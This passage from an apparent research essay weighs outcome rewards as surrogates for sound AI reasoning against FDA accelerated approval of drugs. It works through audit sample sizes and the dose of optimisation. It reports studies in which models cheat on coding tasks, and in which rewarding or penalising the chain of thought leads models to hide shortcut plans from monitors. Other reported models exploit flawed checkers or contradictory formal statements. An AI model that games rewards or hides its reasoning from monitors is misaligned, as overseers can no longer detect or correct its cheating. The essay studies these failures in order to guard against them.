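Yan and colleagues also gave the largest judge the visible outcome before it scored. Its AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, but its scores added hardly more than before to a prediction that already included the outcome, because they largely repeated the information it had been given. A judge of mathematical reasoning that can see the answer is correct may seem accurate for the same reason.

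The hidden endpoint here was a useful test, not sound reasoning. Of the good tests, 91% came from two of the seven software projects. The largest judge was much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which might add more information as judges. No agent trained on the scores, and training could make them less informative, as it did for Agrawal and colleagues' judge.

### The case for leaving written reasoning unrewarded

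Some developers avoid scoring the chain of thought because they want to monitor it for cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes models that openly planned in their reasoning to cheat on coding tasks. A second model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions and outputs. If a reward penalizes such plans, the model may keep cheating but stop writing the plans down.

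Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 1 60% of the time, that a shortcut earns it 95% of the time, and that a judge deducts 0.5 whenever the model mentions a shortcut. On average, honest work earns 0.60, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.45 and a silent one earns 0.95. The penalty means the open shortcut scores below honest work, but training favours the silent shortcut over both.

Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run whose reward took account of the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

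If those features track the real number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11 to about 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to about 80. Anyone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought it had improved greatly. This is a surrogate paradox in the looser sense, because talk of cheating normally accompanies cheating, but training reduced the talk while cheating increased.

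The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. But Google also did a similar run in which the reward was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in the first one.

Preventing rewards from depending on the reasoning also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

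A good reply to this case is that unrewarded reasoning can become misleading too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat in training. When the researchers added a general penalty for drifting from the original model, the models still cheated, but their reasoning read as if they were solving the problem, even though nobody had penalised them for admitting to cheating. The drift penalty probably discouraged them from writing plans to cheat because the original model would rarely have written such plans.

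Answer rewards can also make a model's reasoning uninformative. This happened on puzzles studied by Yu and colleagues, who reversed the decline by adding a reward for informative reasoning. Rewarding a valid derivation differs from punishing a confession because a model can avoid the punishment by not confessing, but to earn the reward it must write something that at least resembles a derivation.

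Whether to reward the reasoning depends on who will use the text. Rewarding how a chain of thought looks makes it worse evidence for an overseer, but rewarding validity is the natural way to get a solution that a student or mathematician can rely on. A developer can often serve both kinds of reader by letting the model reason freely, having it write a separate solution, and scoring only the solution. Training on the solution may still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both texts.

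### Proofs that a program checks

In some parts of mathematics, a program can replace the judge. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from definitions and results it has already checked. Style, confidence and the fame of the conclusion don't affect the outcome.

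Lean checks the argument itself. In the attempt at 35 × 35 with two cancelling errors, the claim that 35 × 30 = 1040 would need its own proof. None exists, so Lean would reject the attempt even though the total is right. Apart from bugs in the kernel, β is zero if the user also confirms that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't use Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps.

α can still be well below 1, because a model may have a sound idea and fail to express it in Lean. In the checker experiments, rejecting good work did less harm than accepting bad work, so this is the better side on which to err. Translation has been the main practical obstacle. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues wrote that automatic methods still struggled with the range and ambiguity of proofs in ordinary language.

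Suppose an AI model submits a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepts it. The conjecture is that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A smooth match is a continuous match without kinks. A disproof therefore needs an "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

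Nobody would have to trust a judge's opinion of that argument. Someone would still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, because a small slip could change its meaning. The conjecture is false if some space has a continuous match with the ordinary sphere, and *no* match between the two is smooth in both directions. Suppose someone instead wrote that some continuous match between the two is not smooth. This is true even when the space is the ordinary sphere, because a sphere can be matched to itself with a kink. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but we would learn nothing from it about exotic spheres.

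Definitions can hide similar errors. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A reader has to check both the statement and the definitions it uses. That takes expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and the definitions often come from a shared library that many people have used.

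The risk grows when acceptance by Lean becomes a training reward. If a program translates thousands of problems into Lean, some translations will contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. A model could learn to look for a contradiction in every problem before attempting the mathematics, because training reinforces tricks that work on many problems. If the model also writes the statement, it can make the theorem easier to prove. People or a separate system should therefore set the statements in advance and test them, for example by checking that the assumptions can all hold at once.

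Lean checks only the finished proof. The chain of thought that led to it may be muddled or misleading, so formal proof does not help an overseer who wants to know how the model found the answer. Formal proof also requires a question that can be stated formally. A medical recommendation or an estimate in physics depends on evidence and approximations as well as deduction, so a reward for that kind of reasoning still relies on a judge who can make mistakes.

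## What drug regulation suggests for reward design

When no program can check the reasoning, a developer has to decide how far to trust an imperfect surrogate. Drug regulators face a similar decision. Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs on uncertain surrogates under special rules, and researchers have followed many of these drugs long enough to see which helped patients.

### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

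The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for drug companies, grades surrogates by the evidence for them. A surrogate is validated if it reliably predicts a benefit to patients, and a drug that improves it can receive traditional approval. Blood pressure qualifies because many different drugs that lower it also reduce strokes. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition while further trials test whether patients benefit. Many markers support neither kind of approval. For example, a drug that brings down a fever may do nothing about the infection causing it.

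The agency usually gives most weight to trial-level association, but rare diseases often have too few trials to measure it, so reviewers rely more on the biology of the disease. They also consider how large the effect on the surrogate is and how long it lasts.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA must now set conditions for the confirmatory trial, such as a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval, and it intends to do so in nearly all cases. Companies report their progress about every six months. The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company delays the trial, if the trial fails to confirm the benefit, if other evidence casts doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness, or if the company advertises it misleadingly. A drug should not get accelerated approval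 if a confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

The details are still changing. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) is a draft on how to apply the new requirement. For rare diseases, the agency has become more flexible. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on individually tailored treatments for diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, described a path to approval "based on the experience of individuals", according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In October the agency announced that it would "reimagine" its regulation of rare-disease treatments, as Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*.

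### The record of accelerated approval

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither for 19 (41%). The other seven had no results yet.

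The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, at least nine of them without a demonstrated improvement in survival or quality of life. Of all 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, the agency based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on tumour shrinkage, and it granted one after a negative trial. In most cases, then, it confirmed a surrogate using either another surrogate or a new measurement of the same one.

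The missing results are probably worse than the published ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials, 34 of which showed a significant effect on survival. Drugs with a survival benefit reached full approval after a median of 2.2 years, and the others after 3.7 years. Anyone who judges the programme early will therefore overestimate its success rate.

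These figures do not measure how often surrogates fail in general. A trial can miss a real benefit, and the FDA uses accelerated approval when it is unsure of the surrogate. The programme also covers only some of the drugs that rely on surrogates. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 study found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate. Those approvals do not carry the same requirement for a confirmatory trial.

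### What waiting would have cost

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what older Americans gained from the FDA approving cancer drugs early. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people insured by Medicare, the public programme for over-65s, received cancer drugs during early access. Only 45% of them got a drug that extended survival for its approved use, and 17% got one for a use that the company later withdrew. But early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, or about five months per patient.

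Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The estimate depends on a model that extrapolates from trial results, but a few very good drugs can plausibly justify early access for a group in which most patients gain nothing. This supports both acting on surrogates and finding out quickly which drugs work.

Surrogates also make trials smaller. In *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, the trials behind accelerated approvals had a median of 164 patients per approved use, compared with 520 for the confirmatory trials. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours faster drug development, argues that delay also discourages research. It cites a study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours.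 Short-term surrogates were the basis for 92% of blood cancer approvals, compared with 53% for solid tumours. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole investment gap.

Answer keys also make it possible to train on far more problems than people could grade by hand, and in several of the experiments above, reasoning improved along with accuracy. A developer who refused to use outcome rewards until someone had proved them safe would give up these benefits.

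### Four practices and their equivalents for a reward

The FDA accepts a surrogate for a particular use. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each surrogate with a disease, a group of patients and usually a type of drug. Blood pressure is one of the few that the FDA accepts whatever the drug's mechanism. For osteoporosis in men, the FDA accepts bone density for three classes of drug, and only after the treatment has been shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Fluoride, which increased bone density without making bone stronger, is not in any of the three classes.

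A developer can write a similar entry for a reward, such as "correct final answers, free-response algebra, this checker, this family of models, up to 500 training steps." Multiple-choice questions or a new checker would each need a separate entry. The developer could first show that training improves the reasoning on problems that experts can grade, then rely on answers for closely related problems. Schultzberg says the strongest assumption in his paper is that the next change resembles the past ones. A narrow entry makes that assumption easier to defend.

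The entry should apply to old rewards as well as new ones. Institute for Progress reports that researchers took more than a decade, until December 2025, to get bone density formally qualified as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials. Meanwhile, 22 of 37 markers regularly used for other chronic diseases had no published pooled analysis linking effects on the marker to effects on patients. A developer makes the same mistake by demanding strong evidence for a new process reward while using answer rewards out of habit.

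The second practice is to keep measuring the true endpoint after approval. For a reward, this means grading the reasoning in a random sample of responses throughout training and after it. A sample of only suspicious responses cannot show how common unsound reasoning is. A developer who stops measuring will not notice when the surrogate stops working, and neither will a company that launches products on test scores alone.

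Regulators also look for harm that the surrogate doesn't measure, although the small, short trials behind accelerated approval reveal little about rare or delayed effects. Developers can likewise measure properties that the reward ignores before and after training, such as whether answers still depend on the written reasoning, how well the model does in subjects outside the training set, and how often it exploits a faulty checker. An accuracy test would have missed the decline in the puzzle-solving models whose reasoning shrank to almost nothing. A developer has to examine about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000.

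Finally, the FDA can withdraw a drug whose confirmatory trial fails, and it removes a surrogate from its table if the expected benefit does not appear. Before training, a developer should decide what audit result will end the use of a reward, when the audit is due and who will decide. If the audit fails, the developer can restore the last version of the model that passed and delete the reward's entry so that the next team does not use it. A late audit should count as a failed one, since unfavorable results for cancer drugs tended to arrive late.

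The timing of regular approval matters because withdrawal is harder afterward. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that Edward Cliff, one of the researchers behind the study of 46 drug uses, warned that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" once it grants this approval. A developer similarly loses leverage when it releases a model's weights or trains other models on that model's solutions.

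### How many answers to grade

Suppose that 90% of a model's correct answers rest on sound reasoning before training, and the developer wants to notice if this share falls to 85%. Graders read n randomly chosen correct answers from the original model and n from the trained one. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

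n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 538.

The numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the two samples vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, halving the fall roughly quadruples the required sample size.

The audit therefore needs 538 correct answers from each model, or 1,076 in total. If the developer already knew the original share exactly, 253 answers from the trained model would be enough. Less convenient conditions raise the number:

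| Change to the plan | Correct answers to grade from each model |
|---|---|
| None | 538 |
| A 90% chance of detecting the fall | 746 |
| Ten audits during the run, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 1,017 |
| Four answers to each question, with a correlation of 0.5 in their soundness | 1,345 |
| A judge that accepts 90% of sound solutions and 20% of unsound ones | 1,535 |
| A fall to 88% instead of 85% | 3,024 |

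The judge in the table would pass 83% of correct answers before training and 79.5% after it, so a 5-point fall in the share with sound reasoning would look like a 3.5-point fall. A larger sample makes up for the smaller difference, but not for a judge whose error rates change with training. If the judge accepted 43% of the trained model's unsound solutions, it would pass 83% both times and the fall would not show up at all, so people still have to check its verdicts on both models.

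The share of correct answers with sound reasoning can fall while soundness rises overall, so graders also need a sample of the wrong answers. The fall still matters to someone who trusts the reasoning whenever the answer is right. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while that share fell from 90% to 85%, responses with correct answers but unsound reasoning would rise from 6% to 10.5% of the total.

A training run of 500 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each, produces 512,000 responses. At ten minutes per response, experts would need about 85,000 hours to grade them all, but only about 180 hours for the basic audit. It therefore makes sense to train on the surrogate and spend expert time on checking it.

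### The dose of optimisation

A drug can be safe at one dose and dangerous at another. Similarly, a surrogate may hold under light training and fail under heavy training, a failure researchers call reward over-optimisation. They often measure the dose of training by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, in units called nats. It is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model's responses become less typical of the original.

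The simplest way to apply a small dose is to sample n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.6 nats for the best of four. OpenAI reported that, with models of GPT-3's generation, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could usually reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching that dose by picking the best response would take about 60,000 samples. The surrogate in that work was a learned model of human preferences, so the 10-nat figure does not carry over to answer keys.

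There is also unlikely to be a safe dose for every reward. In the earlier example where a shortcut gradually displaced sound chains, the model with 71% sound chains is only 0.9 nats from the original, and the one with 23% is 2.0 nats away, counting only the shift between the three kinds of chain. Accuracy kept rising between the two, so tracking it would not have revealed that the dose had become harmful.

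The 2026 experiments suggest that harm depends on what the model can exploit as well as on the dose of training. True performance stalled after about 250 steps in the rule-finding tasks, while Zhang's leaky programming tests did no measurable extra harm over 400 steps. Neither result shows at what dose harm begins in the largest systems.

A developer can treat the amount of training as part of what the audit approved. If graders checked the reasoning after 250 and 500 steps, their evidence doesn't cover a run of 2,000. A longer run needs new audits along the way, and the developer should save the model at each one. If soundness peaks before accuracy does, an earlier model may be better to use even though it scores lower.

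### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's chemical structure doesn't change during a trial. Companies choose among compounds by their effect on a surrogate, but picking the best of 100 compounds amounts to only 3.6 nats of selection. Training changes the model after every batch of answers, always towards a higher reward, so it selects far more persistently for answers that exploit weaknesses in the surrogate. A surrogate with a good enough record to satisfy a drug regulator may therefore not be reliable enough to use as a reward.

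In other ways, the developer's position is easier. A developer can measure the true endpoint without waiting for anyone to fall ill or die. The basic audit needs about as many graded answers from each model as a typical confirmatory trial has patients, but graders can finish in weeks. A developer can also rerun a small experiment with another random seed, or deliberately try a reward that seems dangerous. The FDA accepts uncertain surrogates largely because patients cannot wait for years, and that reason is much weaker when the missing evidence takes weeks to collect. It still partly applies to the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat often, and a reward that worked on a small model may fail on a large one.

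Death is also much easier to record than soundness. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics audit, reviewers disagreed about the reasoning much more often than about the answer, and the estimate of β depended heavily on the standard for soundness. Graders need a written standard before they see any responses, with examples of harmless slips and of missing steps that matter, because a larger sample does not settle what counts as a flaw. If the standard changes between audits, the sound share could fall from 90% to 85% even if the model did not change.

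The FDA is also independent of the companies whose drugs it judges. An AI developer usually chooses the reward, grades the results and decides whether to continue, and a failed audit may mean discarding an expensive model. Even with an outside regulator, one cancer drug kept its approval after a negative trial. A developer who wants a failed audit to have consequences should give the grading, and preferably the decision to stop, to people who did not design the reward.
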